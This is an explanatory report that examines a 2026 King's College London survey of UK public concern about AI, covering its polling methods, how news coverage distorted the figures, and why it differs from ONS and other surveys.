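# The 2026 King's College London survey on UK concern about AI

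## What is the King's College London survey, and how was it done?

In June 2026 the polling company Deltapoll asked 2,055 adults in the UK whether they use artificial intelligence (AI), how they feel about it and whether they try to limit their use. Of those surveyed, 42% said that they deliberately limit their use of AI, and 52% said that AI has more risks than benefits. King's College London published both figures on 10 July in *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), the press release for a longer report.

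Kate Devlin, Dylan Orchard and Oriane Peter of King's wrote the report, *AI: the growing UK pushback* (2026), with Jack Stilgoe of University College London. Devlin is professor of artificial intelligence and society, and Stilgoe is professor of science and technology policy. The four call their results "initial findings", so more may follow from the same survey answers. They also drew on a day of discussion held at King's in February.

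In the survey, AI mainly means the recent, consumer-facing kind. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026), a magazine essay from October, describes the findings as resistance to the rapid imposition of "large language models, chatbots and other forms of AI technology". A large language model is a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.

Deltapoll collected the answers from Friday 12 to Monday 15 June. The report came out four weeks later, and many readers heard of it only in August, through news agencies. Emarat Al Youm's *دراسة* (2026), a story from the German agency dpa in an Emirati newspaper, ran on 3 August, seven weeks after the survey. That gap matters little unless opinion changed in the meantime, but comparisons with other surveys should use the June date.

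### The sponsors

Deltapoll did the work for the Digital Futures Institute and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). The institute, which Devlin leads, is part of King's and studies how people live with digital technology. RAi UK is a national research programme that aims to develop AI responsibly rather than campaign against it. It is funded by UK Research and Innovation, the public body that distributes much of the government's research money, and has attracted at least £3 million in "follow on funding" from other grants, according to its annual report (RAi UK, 2025). It also invites businesses, charities, industry associations and think tanks to join as partners.

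The sponsors and the authors overlap. Devlin heads the institute and is a co-investigator on RAi UK, and Stilgoe is a deputy chair in one of RAi UK's divisions. Devlin has also argued publicly, in the October essay, that people should resist the feeling that they cannot push back against AI, while claiming to be a "tech optimist" up to a point.

The sponsors' involvement probably shouldn't worry readers much as far as the counting goes, since an outside firm did that. A sponsor's interests usually show in the choice of questions. *FAQs About Polling*, a guide from the British Polling Council, the industry's self-regulating body, warns that a poll for a pressure group can be fairly worded and still give a partial picture because it covers only one side of an issue. King's and RAi UK are not pressure groups, but the warning still applies to a lesser degree. They set out to learn why people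 limit or reject AI, and a survey with that purpose will have more to offer on reluctance than on enthusiasm. The questionnaire did, however, let people answer that AI has more benefits than risks, or pick "excited" as a word for how they feel.

### The February roundtable

The same two organisations were interested in public reluctance about AI before the survey. On 24 February 2026 they held an invitation-only policy roundtable at King's called "AI: friction, rejection, and resistance". The organisers assumed that a backlash existed. RAi UK (2026) announced the event as a day for exploring the roots of public resistance to AI, including its social, cultural, technological and economic causes, and for asking how to make sure that people's fears are taken seriously.

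"Friction" in the title means whatever slows a process down, such as a form, a waiting period or a second person who has to sign. Companies sell AI tools partly on the promise of removing it. RAi UK argued that this can backfire, because some checks and delays prevent harm. Suppose a council officer reads every benefit claim before refusing it. Software that refuses claims in seconds would save the officer time, but nobody would be reading the claim and notice a wrong date of birth. If that argument is right, some resistance to AI is a sensible objection to losing a safeguard, and better training or slicker products would not remove that resistance.

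As evidence of the backlash, the organisers cited a flash poll (a quick survey on one topic) by the communications firm Edelman, in which 46% of UK respondents said that they reject AI. They gave no question wording, date or sample size, so "reject" could mean anything from refusing to open a chatbot to disliking what companies do with the technology. The poll and the King's survey don't confirm each other, even though 46% is close to the 42% in the King's survey. A person can reject AI on principle but use it every day because an employer insists, or like AI and still set a limit.

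A discussion among invited guests is good for producing explanations, but the researchers needed a poll to find out how many people share them.

### From a panel to a percentage

Deltapoll is a consultancy founded in 2017 and led by the pollsters Joe Twyman and Martin Boon. Most weeks it runs an omnibus, a shared questionnaire on which different clients buy space, and it typically delivers results within 48 hours. In their public summary, Devlin and colleagues name the pollster and give the dates and sample size, but they don't say how Deltapoll reached people. Two thousand responses over a long weekend would fit an online panel, the method now used for most British polling.

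An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys and given details about themselves, such as age, sex and region. For each poll, the company uses those details to choose and invite a group that resembles the population. The British Polling Council puts most emphasis on this selection. A poll whose organisers choose the respondents is likely to be more reliable than one that anybody can join, like a vote on a newspaper's website.

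The people who respond never match the population exactly, so pollsters then weight the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. For example, 1,427 people answered one question in a survey on AI by the research company Verian (2026). The youngest age group had 103 respondents, where the population profile called for about 150, so each counted, on average, as roughly one and a half people. In the age groups next to the middle, where Verian had too many respondents, each counted as less than one.

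To weight on several traits at once, pollsters usually use raking. They adjust the weights to match the target for age, then for sex, then for region. Each adjustment can slightly disturb the earlier ones, so they repeat the cycle until every trait matches its target. Deltapoll (2026) describes using rake weights in its voting polls, but that does not establish which traits it used for the King's survey.

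Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured and has a target for. If the panel has too few people over 70, the pollster can give more weight to those it does have. But a 70-year-old who fills in surveys online may feel quite differently about AI from one who avoids computers, and giving the first more weight won't reveal the views of the second. The Reuters Institute at Oxford defends online samples for its own research partly on the grounds that its subject, the use of digital media, is itself online. That defence is weaker for a survey about avoiding a digital technology. It is hard to say whether this problem makes the 42% too high or too low. People who are rarely online presumably use less AI, but they might not describe that as deliberately limiting their use.

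In a random-probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and nobody gets in by volunteering. Verian, for instance, built its panel by drawing addresses at random from Royal Mail's list and inviting the people who lived there. The research organisation NatCen also keeps a panel of this type. For the survey in its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, it took answers by telephone as well as online so that people without internet access could take part. Such samples cost more and take longer, and they are still subject to error because many of the people invited don't respond. The British Polling Council notes that random sampling has the better foundation in statistical theory, but that quota samples, in which interviewers fill set numbers for each type of person, have historically proved about as reliable.

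Speed also involves a trade-off, because a four-day poll can only reach people who are available in those four days. The Office for National Statistics also asked about AI that month, but ran its survey over nearly four weeks, from 3 to 28 June (ONS, 2026).

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample would miss the true figure by a little, through the luck of who happened to be in it. The margin of error measures that luck. For a percentage p (written as a fraction) from a sample of n people, the usual formula is

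1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%. With 2,055 people, 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,055 is about 0.000122. Its square root is about 0.011, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.0216, or 2.2 percentage points either way. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if Deltapoll had run the same poll 20 times at the same moment, about 19 of the results should fall within 2.2 points of the true figure.

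This gives a range of roughly 40% to 44% for people who deliberately limit their use, and 49.8% to 54.2% for people who see more risks than benefits. Because the second range starts just below 50%, the survey does not quite establish that a majority of UK adults see more risks. Only 34% chose benefits, though, which is far enough below the figure for risks to establish that risks was the more common choice.

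A bigger sample would have had a limited effect on the margin of error, because halving the margin takes four times as many people. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about 3.1 points, and Deltapoll's sample, which was twice that size, reduced it by less than one point.

The 2.2-point margin is also a best case. The formula assumes a random sample, which an online panel isn't, although pollsters quote the margin anyway. Weighting widens the margin too, because a sample in which some people count for more than others is only as precise as a smaller, equally weighted one. If the weights left the King's sample with the precision of 1,600 equally weighted people, the margin would be about 2.5 points. The margin is also larger for groups within the sample. It is 5.7 points for a group of 300, and about 8 points for the difference between two groups of that size.

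That last point affects the report's comparisons between generations. It also applies to comparisons between people from different economic backgrounds, which the report makes according to *The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's student newspaper, Roar News. Deltapoll writes that a sample of around 2,000 "inevitably leaves gaps or small samples" for major demographic groups. In its voting polls, it now fills those gaps with respondents from earlier rounds, but a survey on a new set of questions has no earlier rounds to use.

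These calculations cover only random error, which is as likely to push a result up as down. A panel that over-represents confident internet users, or a question that nudges people towards one answer, pushes results in the same direction every time, and interviewing more people does not correct this.

### The questions

The best way to check for that kind of error is to read the exact questions, but King's and RAi UK did not include them with the percentages they published in the press release and on the report's web page. They also left out the full lists of possible answers, the weighting scheme and the number of people each percentage is based on.

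Deltapoll asked people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, pick words for their feelings about it, and rate it alongside things like the NHS and wind turbines. It also asked whether they limit their use of AI, offering a list of possible reasons, and how hard they would find it to avoid AI altogether. People could add comments in their own words.

The missing details change what some of the numbers mean. On risks and benefits, 52% and 34% leave 14% who gave some other answer, which could have been "about equal", "don't know" or a mixture. Depending on how the question about deliberately limiting AI use was worded, people who never use AI might or might not count as limiting it. The base matters most for the figures on why people limit their use. King's reports that 29% chose privacy and security concerns as a reason, which is about 600 respondents if the base is everyone surveyed, but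 about 250 if it is only those who limit their use.

The word "AI" also covers many uses, and people's views differ greatly from one use to another. For this reason, when NatCen surveyed the public in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, it asked about particular uses in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance. Someone asked about AI as a whole has to combine their views on all these uses into one answer, without saying whether they had, for example, a chatbot or a police camera in mind.

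Readers who want to settle these points can consult Deltapoll, which Pack's *Latest general election voting intention opinion polls* lists as a member of the British Polling Council. The council's members commit to posting the questions and detailed tables for their published polls, and to answering reasonable requests for more information.

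## What did the survey find, and what did news reports change?

In its July press release, King's College London gave nine percentages from the June survey.

| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own use of AI | Deliberately limit how much they use | 42% |
| Risks and benefits | AI has more risks than benefits | 52% |
| Risks and benefits | AI has more benefits than risks | 34% |
| Avoiding AI | Difficult or impossible to avoid exposure, even if they wanted to | 70% |
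| Reason for limiting use | Concern about data privacy, security and compliance | 29% |
| Reason for limiting use | Prefer to keep doing work the way they do it now | 22% |
| Positive feelings | Towards the NHS | 63% |
| Positive feelings | Towards wind turbines | 51% |
| Positive feelings | Towards AI | 29% |

It is a coincidence that 29% appears twice. The two reasons may also have a smaller base than the other rows.

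At least 12% of respondents, or about 250 people, must have said both that they limit their use of AI and that they would struggle to avoid it, since 42% gave the first answer and 70% gave the second. The two answers are compatible because a person can decide not to open a chatbot but has little say over the software that an employer or a phone company installs. Devlin quotes one respondent who saw "a vast difference" between no longer using AI and no longer being exposed to it.

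### Feelings about AI

Only 29% of respondents felt positive about AI. Some of the other 71% were presumably neutral or unsure, but King's did not include the negative ratings in the release. Wind turbines are probably the more useful of the two comparisons, because nearly everyone in the UK has used the NHS and many people feel loyal to it. Companies often introduce wind turbines, like AI, without giving the people who live with them much say. Some communities campaign against turbines, but they still scored 22 points higher than AI.

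Deltapoll included AI in a longer list of what King's College London describes as "public figures, places and groups". The release names only two other items, and both scored higher than AI. Some of the public figures may well have scored lower, so AI could have come anywhere from the middle of the list to the bottom.

Respondents also chose words to describe how they feel about AI. The most common choice was "nervous", as in 2023, according to the student paper Roar News. Roar News describes this as the feeling of "the majority", but the most popular word on a list can be chosen by much less than half of respondents. Boomers (born roughly from 1946 to 1964) were more likely to feel "angry" and "nervous", while Millennials (1981 to 1996) and Gen Z (1997 onwards) described themselves as "confident" and "excited".

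In a written comment, one person told the researchers, "We just don't know what's real or not anymore." Neither of the two leading reasons for limiting AI use covers this worry about fake or unreliable material. Another person used AI every day and felt unable to "get away without using it now", but was worried and sad about that and wished that AI "wasn't a thing". Both comments come from Roar News, whose writer presumably picked them because they were striking. They illustrate what some people think, but can't show how common those thoughts are.

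### Mixed views

In the release, Devlin said that many individuals "hold both opinions at once", recognising AI's possible uses and benefits while worrying about the downsides. In her interpretation, the public does not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of AI. This is plausible, since someone might be glad to have a chatbot draft a difficult letter and still dislike not knowing where the personal details in it will end up.

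The risk-benefit question doesn't measure how many people feel this way, because respondents give only an overall verdict. Someone who sees large benefits and slightly larger risks gives the same answer as someone who sees no benefits. The 52% could therefore include many people with mixed views or only a few. It would be better to ask about benefits and risks separately, then count the people who rate both highly.

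The most direct support for Devlin's view is the release's remark that the 42% who limit their use include "some of those who are positive about AI", which means that some people are both favourable and reluctant. King's didn't say how many, and the table's percentages aren't enough to work it out. Since the 42% and the 29% who feel positive add up to well under 100%, the overlap could be anything from a handful of people to everyone who feels positive about AI.

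Two other rows give a firmer minimum. While 34% of respondents said that AI has more benefits than risks, only 29% felt positive about it. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 5% of respondents see more benefits than risks but do not feel positive about AI. The true share is probably higher, because some people who feel positive may see more risks than benefits.

The results for Gen Z are weaker evidence. Its members called themselves confident and excited, yet most of them worry about the risks. The same people may feel both ways, or some may be enthusiastic and others worried. "Confident" is also ambiguous. Devlin and colleagues report that Gen Z are "overwhelmingly confident in their ability" to use AI, but a person can be very good at using a technology without thinking well of it.

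Devlin is probably right that mixed views are common, but "many" is a judgement, and neither King's nor RAi UK gave a figure when they announced the report. If she is right, "anti-AI" is a poor description of the 52%. Yet in the same statement she said that anti-AI sentiment "seems to be on the rise", and King's put "popularity starts to wane" in the headline. Journalists who read the release quickly would have come away with the simpler story that the public was turning against AI.

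### The August story

The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published a long Arabic version of the dpa story on 2 August, a day before Emarat Al Youm. The Saudi site Ajel News published a short English version, *Study finds rising concerns over AI and declining user trust in UK* (2026), and the Emirati magazine Al Jundi published another, *Study Finds Growing Public Concern Over Artificial Intelligence*, which follows the dpa text almost paragraph by paragraph.

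In Al Bayan's version, dpa called the survey "recent" and gave no dates, so readers could easily have taken it for an August poll. The story had also been translated at least once, so translators rather than dpa's reporters may have made some of the changes below.

Several of the changes are harmless. The story placed Stilgoe at King's, but he works at University College London. This error makes the report look like the work of a single university but doesn't affect the results. The story also called RAi UK "the UK AI organisation", a name that could suggest an official body or a trade association and makes the report harder to trace. The researchers said people are "pushing back" against AI, and the story presented this as a warning that people are "resisting" it, which means much the same. Finally, the story included background from dpa about record share prices and technology executives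 who dismiss the idea that enthusiasm is fading, but readers are unlikely to mistake this for survey results.

### From limiting to quitting

The change to what the 42% figure measures is more serious. According to dpa, 42% of respondents had begun to limit their use of chatbots, but the King's figure is for people who deliberately limit how much AI they use.

"Begun" turns a description of current behaviour into a claim that behaviour has changed. A retired teacher who tried ChatGPT once, disliked it and has avoided it ever since could truthfully say that she deliberately limits her use of AI, but she has not recently started to cut down. "Chatbots" also narrows the claim. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day but refuses to use AI image generators is limiting their use of AI but not their use of chatbots.

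Other outlets went further. Ajel News wrote in its summary of the story that 42% were "reducing their use of chatbot applications", and its headline referred to falling trust, although King's announced no figure for trust. In July, before dpa's story, the Spanish science news agency Agencia SINC published *Más del 40 % de los adultos de Reino Unido ya limita*, which gave the 42% correctly but introduced it by saying that people are giving up AI ("está dejando de usar"). The article also dated the survey to 2025, possibly through a misreading of "2055 adults".

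King's deserves some of the blame. Its release opened by claiming that people are "increasingly choosing to limit or reject" AI tools, but the only figures it gave for two dates were about risks and benefits. A reporter who relied on that sentence could reasonably have written "have begun limiting".

News coverage also simplified people's reasons for limiting their use. King's wrote that people do so "largely due to privacy and security concerns". Whether "largely" is fair depends on which group the 29% who gave this reason were drawn from. If they are 29% of everyone surveyed, they could be as many as seven in ten of the people who limit their use. If they are 29% of the people who limit their use, about seven in ten of that group did not give this reason. Agencia SINC dropped "largely" and attributed the whole 42% to privacy and security, which goes beyond the published figures on either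 reading.

### Risks and supporters

The dpa story reported near the top that more than half of respondents thought AI carried great risks, which Al Jundi rendered as "significant risks". Deltapoll had instead asked them to compare AI's risks with its benefits. Many people think that cars pose significant risks but that their benefits are greater. If Deltapoll had asked whether AI poses significant risks, the share who agreed might well have been higher than 52%. The dpa story gave the correct comparison a few paragraphs later, so the error mainly affects people who stopped reading early or quoted only the opening. Ajel News avoided the error by writing that the risks "outweigh the benefits".

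The later paragraph described a four-point rise in the share seeing more risks since "the previous survey", without giving that survey's date. King's was comparing June 2026 with October 2023. A four-point rise over 32 months is slow, if it is real, but a reader who assumed the previous survey was last year would think opinion was moving quickly.

The most misleading change concerns the people who like AI. King's College London quoted Stilgoe as saying that companies often assume the people most familiar with a technology will like it most, but that "even the people who use it most are ambivalent". In the dpa version, he said that AI's strongest supporters had grown more worried over time and had become its most hesitant users. The story's opening went further, describing supporters who had begun cutting back on AI or had stopped using it.

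Stilgoe was talking about heavy users, who are not necessarily supporters, as the comment from the unhappy daily user shows. He was comparing them with people who use AI less, which researchers can do with a single survey. The altered quotation describes supporters changing their minds. To find that out, researchers would normally have to question the same people at least twice, but King's compared two separate surveys. The release does support the more modest claim that some people who are positive about AI limit their use of it.

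The dpa story made a similar mistake about choice, reporting that many respondents were uncomfortable about being forced to use AI chatbots. The 70% in the King's survey were answering a broader question about exposure to AI, which can happen to someone who never uses a chatbot, for example when a company uses AI to sort job applications. Some respondents surely feel forced to use chatbots, but King's gave no percentage for them.

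### Jobs, "rogue" chatbots and skills

The dpa story began by linking opposition to AI with fears about privacy, job losses and so-called "rogue" chatbots, presumably ones that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Emarat Al Youm left out the word "rogue" and reported rising fears about "so-called chatbots" in general.

The King's release names only the two most common reasons for limiting AI use. Privacy comes first, and neither job losses nor rogue chatbots are mentioned as reasons. Some respondents may still have worried about them, and fear for jobs could have ranked third or much lower. Fear for jobs might also be a poor reason to limit one's own use, even for somebody who is very worried. An office worker who expects AI to replace junior staff may use it more to keep up.

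A separate King's College London study published in May, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, provides better evidence about jobs. It found that nearly six in ten people agreed with a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years because of AI. People were somewhat less concerned about their own jobs. So dpa was right that many people in the UK fear job losses, but it led its story with that fear when the published results of the survey it was covering do not include it.

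The press release strengthened the report's claim about skills before any journalist saw it. On the report's web page, Devlin and colleagues wrote that a rejection of AI "is not simply due to lack of skills", so a lack of skills can be part of the reason for some people. The press release left out "simply" and stated that when people choose not to use AI, "it isn't because they lack the skills". dpa repeated the stronger version, and Ajel News added that these people avoid AI because of privacy and "personal comfort". Roar News, however, lists a lack of skill in writing prompts (the instructions a user types) among the common reasons for rejecting AI, along with AI not working as people would like. That account contradicts the press release but is consistent with the more cautious wording on the web page.

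## Why do surveys disagree on how many people see more risk than benefit?

Two surveys in June 2026 differed by 14 points on whether AI has more risks than benefits. In the King's survey, 52% said it does, while the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, found 38%. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. Changing opinion can't explain the gap either, because Deltapoll conducted the King's interviews over four days in the middle of the ONS's four weeks.

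The most likely cause is that ONS let people answer that the risks and benefits are equal and Deltapoll apparently did not.

### The ONS survey

ONS (2026) drew a random sample of 8,710 households from people who had completed its labour force survey or an earlier round of its Opinions and Lifestyle Survey. Between 3 and 28 June, 3,510 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain responded, a response rate of 40%. ONS then weighted their answers to match the population.

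Before answering the questions on AI, respondents read a definition of AI as a technology that learns to perform tasks by processing large amounts of data. The examples given were virtual assistants such as Alexa, personalised recommendations, chatbots such as ChatGPT, facial recognition, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostic tools.

When ONS asked about risks and benefits, 38% said AI has more risks, 13% said it has more benefits, 43% said the two are equal and 5% didn't know. King's gave no figure for people who see the two as equal, which was the most common answer in the ONS survey.

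### The effect of a middle option

When a survey offers a middle option, fewer people choose "more risks" and fewer choose "more benefits". For example, a woman might like the idea of AI reading cancer scans but worry about scammers using it to imitate her son's voice. If she can say that the risks and benefits are equal, she may well do so. If she has to choose between "more risks" and "more benefits", she will pick whichever seems slightly larger that day.

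In *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asked people whether AI's potential benefits to society outweigh the risks or the reverse, without offering "equal" as an answer. Of those asked, 52% chose risks, 45% chose benefits, and only 3% chose "don't know" or "neither of these". Australians may see AI differently from people in the UK, but the result suggests that few people avoid choosing a side when "equal" isn't an option.

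One way to compare surveys with different options is to count only the people who saw more risk or more benefit. In the ONS survey, 38% saw more risk and 13% saw more benefit, so risk made up about 75% of those answers. In the King's survey, the figures were 52% and 34%, so risk made up about 60%. On this measure, the ONS results are more negative, despite the lower headline figure. The gap between risk and benefit is also larger in the ONS survey, at 25 percentage points compared with 18 in the King's survey.

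The 75% figure shouldn't be quoted on its own, though, because it leaves out nearly half of the ONS respondents. Those who took a side when they could easily have avoided it also probably hold firmer views than the rest.

For the middle option to account for the whole difference between the ONS and King's results, 14% of adults would have to move from "equal" or "don't know" to "more risks", and 21% to "more benefits". This group would then favour benefits by three to two, whereas people who took a side in the ONS survey favoured risks by three to one.

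That sounds odd, but another ONS question makes it more believable. ONS asked whether AI "will benefit" the respondent personally, and 36% agreed, 37% neither agreed nor disagreed and 27% disagreed. Since only 13% said AI has more benefits than risks, at least 23% of adults expect to gain from AI but did not say its benefits are greater than its risks. Many of them presumably answered "equal", and some would choose benefits if they had to pick one or the other. Others might not, because a person can expect to save time at work and still think AI is bad for the country.

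### The missing answer options

Without the answer options for the King's survey, we can only infer that it lacked a middle option. Just 14% of people in it chose neither risks nor benefits, while 43% chose "equal" in the ONS survey. That gap would be hard to explain if Deltapoll had offered "equal" as plainly as ONS did.

King's College London's comparison figures for October 2023 also leave 14% outside the two verdicts, which suggests that the options were the same then. Deltapoll most likely offered the two verdicts and "don't know", perhaps with a "neither" option that few people chose. If the full questionnaire shows otherwise, the other differences between the surveys would have to explain the disagreement.

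### Who took part

The two surveys covered slightly different populations. Deltapoll interviewed adults across the UK, while ONS left out Northern Ireland and included people aged 16 and 17. Neither difference could have changed the results much. Northern Ireland has just under 3% of the UK's population, so even if every adult there had answered "more risks", including them would have raised the ONS figure from 38% to just under 40%. Including teenagers could have had little effect because ONS found no differences between age groups in the share who see more risks.

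A bigger difference is how the surveys found their respondents. ESRA, the European Survey Research Association, has urged journalists to look for probability-based samples, and has criticised the use of words like "representative" to defend poor polls. By that standard the ONS survey is the better of the two, but six in ten of the sampled households did not respond, and everyone in the sample had already shown they were willing to answer official surveys.

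If Deltapoll used an online panel, as seems likely, its respondents were probably more comfortable with technology than the public as a whole. That might help explain why 34% of them saw more benefits, against 13% in the ONS survey. But such a sample would also tend to lower the share who see more risks, which was higher in the King's survey. So the sample can't easily explain the headline gap, though it may well have contributed to the difference between 60% and 75% among people who took a side.

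### What people had in mind

The definition ONS showed could have pushed answers in either direction. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023) reports on a survey that asked British adults about 17 uses of AI separately. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for ten uses, concerns outweighed benefits for five, and the two were evenly balanced for the other two. Nine in ten people thought using AI to detect cancer was broadly beneficial, while 72% were concerned about driverless cars.

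The ONS definition mentions both medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles. After reading both examples, a respondent might decide that the good and the bad cancel out, which would add to the 43%. Someone who reads no definition may think only of chatbots, or of whatever was in the news that week. NatCen also showed people a definition before the AI questions in its 2024 survey. King's has not said whether Deltapoll used one.

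Question order can also affect the results. A person who has just ticked three reasons for avoiding AI may then judge it more harshly. If Deltapoll asked about limiting AI use before it asked about risks and benefits, the 52% could be a little too high. King's hasn't published the order, and measuring the size of the effect would require an experiment that gives half the respondents one order and half the other.

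### False answers in online panels

Panel companies usually reward members for completing surveys, so a person can earn more by opening several accounts, making up an age and ethnicity for each, and clicking through the questions without reading them. In 2026 a prominent British survey collapsed for this kind of reason.

YouGov carried out the survey on church attendance in 2024 for the Bible Society, a Christian charity. The charity reported that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov later re-analysed the data with newer tools and found enough fraudulent respondents "to make a few points difference to the key result". Staff had not applied some of YouGov's anti-fraud measures effectively. The Bible Society withdrew the report in March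 2026.

Random-probability surveys had already cast doubt on the finding. Pew Research Center cited the British Social Attitudes survey, in which 6% of 18- to 34-year-olds were Christian churchgoers in 2024, down from 8% in 2018. NatCen's *No revival in sight* also reports that attendance in Britain is below its pre-pandemic level.

The church survey was unusually exposed to fraud. In its *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov explained that it had set combined quotas for age and ethnicity to reach more young people from minority groups. Fraudulent respondents have more influence in groups like these because fewer genuine panel members are available to fill the places.

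Churchgoing was also uncommon, which makes a survey more sensitive to false answers. If 8% of people go to church, only about 4% of respondents need to falsely claim to go for the result to reach 12%. For false answers to move the risk-benefit result from 38% to 52%, nearly a quarter of the sample would have to be false respondents who all chose "more risks". People who click at random don't all choose the same answer. If one in ten of Deltapoll's respondents had chosen between risks and benefits at random, the true figures would be about 52% and 32%, barely different from the published ones.

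False answers are therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the King's and ONS surveys. They could distort the King's findings about young people more, because that group is smaller and YouGov had trouble with it.

### Answers written by AI

AI has made it cheaper to produce false survey answers that look sensible. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* describing an AI program that could complete surveys by itself. He argues in the abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

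Other survey researchers think that Westwood overstated the danger. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases that they say the study treats as one. A real panel member may ask a chatbot for help with a written answer. A person may give a survey link to an AI agent, which fills in the form. Or an agent may join a panel and keep answering surveys with no human involved. They argue that Westwood showed an agent completing a survey but never tested whether one could stay in a working panel.

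The distinction matters because panel companies check more than the answers. Rothschild and colleagues describe platforms that record each member's behaviour over time, verify devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent that passes a trick question would still need a believable account history. One of the five researchers works at Prolific, a company that supplies online survey participants, and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected their reply, and they published it themselves. Their argument about what Westwood tested is still good, but it doesn't show that panels are free of AI agents.

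The market research industry has been similarly sceptical. Research Live's opinion piece *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* calls the threat of bots flooding panels "largely imagined". It points out that Westwood's agent was detectable in some respects, for example because it named nearly 75% of US state capitals correctly, far more than most people could. But a fraudster could tell an agent to get more of them wrong, and AI agents have improved a great deal since the study.

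Pollsters have responded with more automated checking. Ipsos, for example, uses real-time fraud detection and tries to keep every stage from sampling to reporting under its own control. Clients mostly have to take such checks on trust. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* quotes the charity as saying it spent three months investigating YouGov's data before publication but had no access to the systems that detect ineligible respondents. King's and RAi UK were in a similar position as clients of Deltapoll, and Devlin and colleagues do not describe any fraud checks in their public summary.

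### Testing the explanation on other polls

If the middle option matters as much as the comparison suggests, polls in which more people avoid taking a side should generally have lower figures for risk. One test is the survey described in *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. The institute surveyed 3,727 UK adults through an Ipsos panel between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Milmo (2025) reported in *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank* that 38% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. That leaves 42% who said neither.

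| Survey | Risks | Benefits | Neither side | Risks, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute, Australia, 2024 | 52% | 45% | 3% | 54% |
| King's College London, UK, June 2026 | 52% | 34% | 14% | 60% |
| Tony Blair Institute, UK, 2025 (economy only) | 38% | 20% | 42% | 66% |
| ONS, Great Britain, June 2026 | 38% | 13% | 48% | 75% |

The figures fit the prediction. They also show that, among people who took a side, the share who see more risk than benefit rises as the middle group grows. One possible reason is that people who think AI is mostly harmful hold that view more firmly than people who think it is mostly useful, so a middle option attracts more of the second group. Four surveys from two countries can't prove this, especially as one covers only the economy. A proper test would offer the middle option to a random half of a single sample.

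Verian's poll of 1,427 adults in Great Britain, carried out from 12 to 15 December 2025, asked instead how concerned people were about specific problems with AI. It used a random-sample panel and offered a neutral option, yet its figures were much higher than either 38% or 52%. Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) reports that 75% were very or fairly concerned about people using AI irresponsibly, 74% about its use to spread misinformation, 72% about it replacing human judgement in critical decisions, 71% about people becoming dependent on it and 67% about companies using it to replace workers.

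A neutral option evidently doesn't guarantee a low figure. On irresponsible use, only 8% said they were neither concerned nor unconcerned. Respondents had little reason to be neutral, because the question was about something bad, with no benefit to set against it. Someone who thinks AI is wonderful can still be concerned about its misuse. Verian found that 68% of people who were very concerned about dependency used AI tools at least occasionally.

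The same applies to a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults in which 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity and 20% were not. These answers concern one possible danger, so they don't show whether people see more risk than benefit in AI as a whole.

Verian also asked two questions about each of three subjects, one about concern and one about confidence. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) gives the detailed results, so readers can compare the same people's answers from the same few days.

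| Subject | Concerned | Not confident | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI results | 61% | 32% | 29% |
| Fair and impartial recommendations | 54% | 27% | 26% |
| Own ability to identify AI content | 59% | 28% | 39% |

On each subject, roughly twice as many people were concerned as lacked confidence. The difference on accuracy is 29 points, about double the gap between the King's and ONS surveys, and neither the sample nor the date can explain any of it because both questions came from the same poll. A person can be fairly confident that a chatbot is right and still worry about the times when it is wrong, so the two questions are not exact opposites. But a journalist could truthfully report either that six in ten Britons are concerned about AI's accuracy or that only a third lack confidence in it.

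## Has concern grown since 2023?

Concern has probably grown since 2023, but the King's survey is not the best evidence for it. King's College London reported that the share of UK adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. These changes are only just large enough to distinguish from chance. ONS found a much larger rise over almost the same period, and its figures also give some idea of when opinion changed.

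### The 2023 baseline

The October 2023 figures almost certainly come from a survey commissioned by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government unit, before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit that November. According to the Centre's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), Deltapoll interviewed about 10,000 adults online in nine countries between 9 and 13 October, including 1,090 in the UK.

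The pollster, month and subject all match, but this is still an inference. The Centre's summary says "more risks" was the most common answer in the UK, which is consistent with 48% against 38%. The government published data tables alongside the summary, and finding those two percentages in the UK results would confirm the inference.

If the inference is right, the comparison is more reliable, because a pollster that repeats a question in the same way tends to repeat its errors, and errors of the same size in both years cancel out. For example, if Deltapoll's respondents were a little too comfortable with technology, and "more risks" came out two points too low each time, the four-point rise would still be correct.

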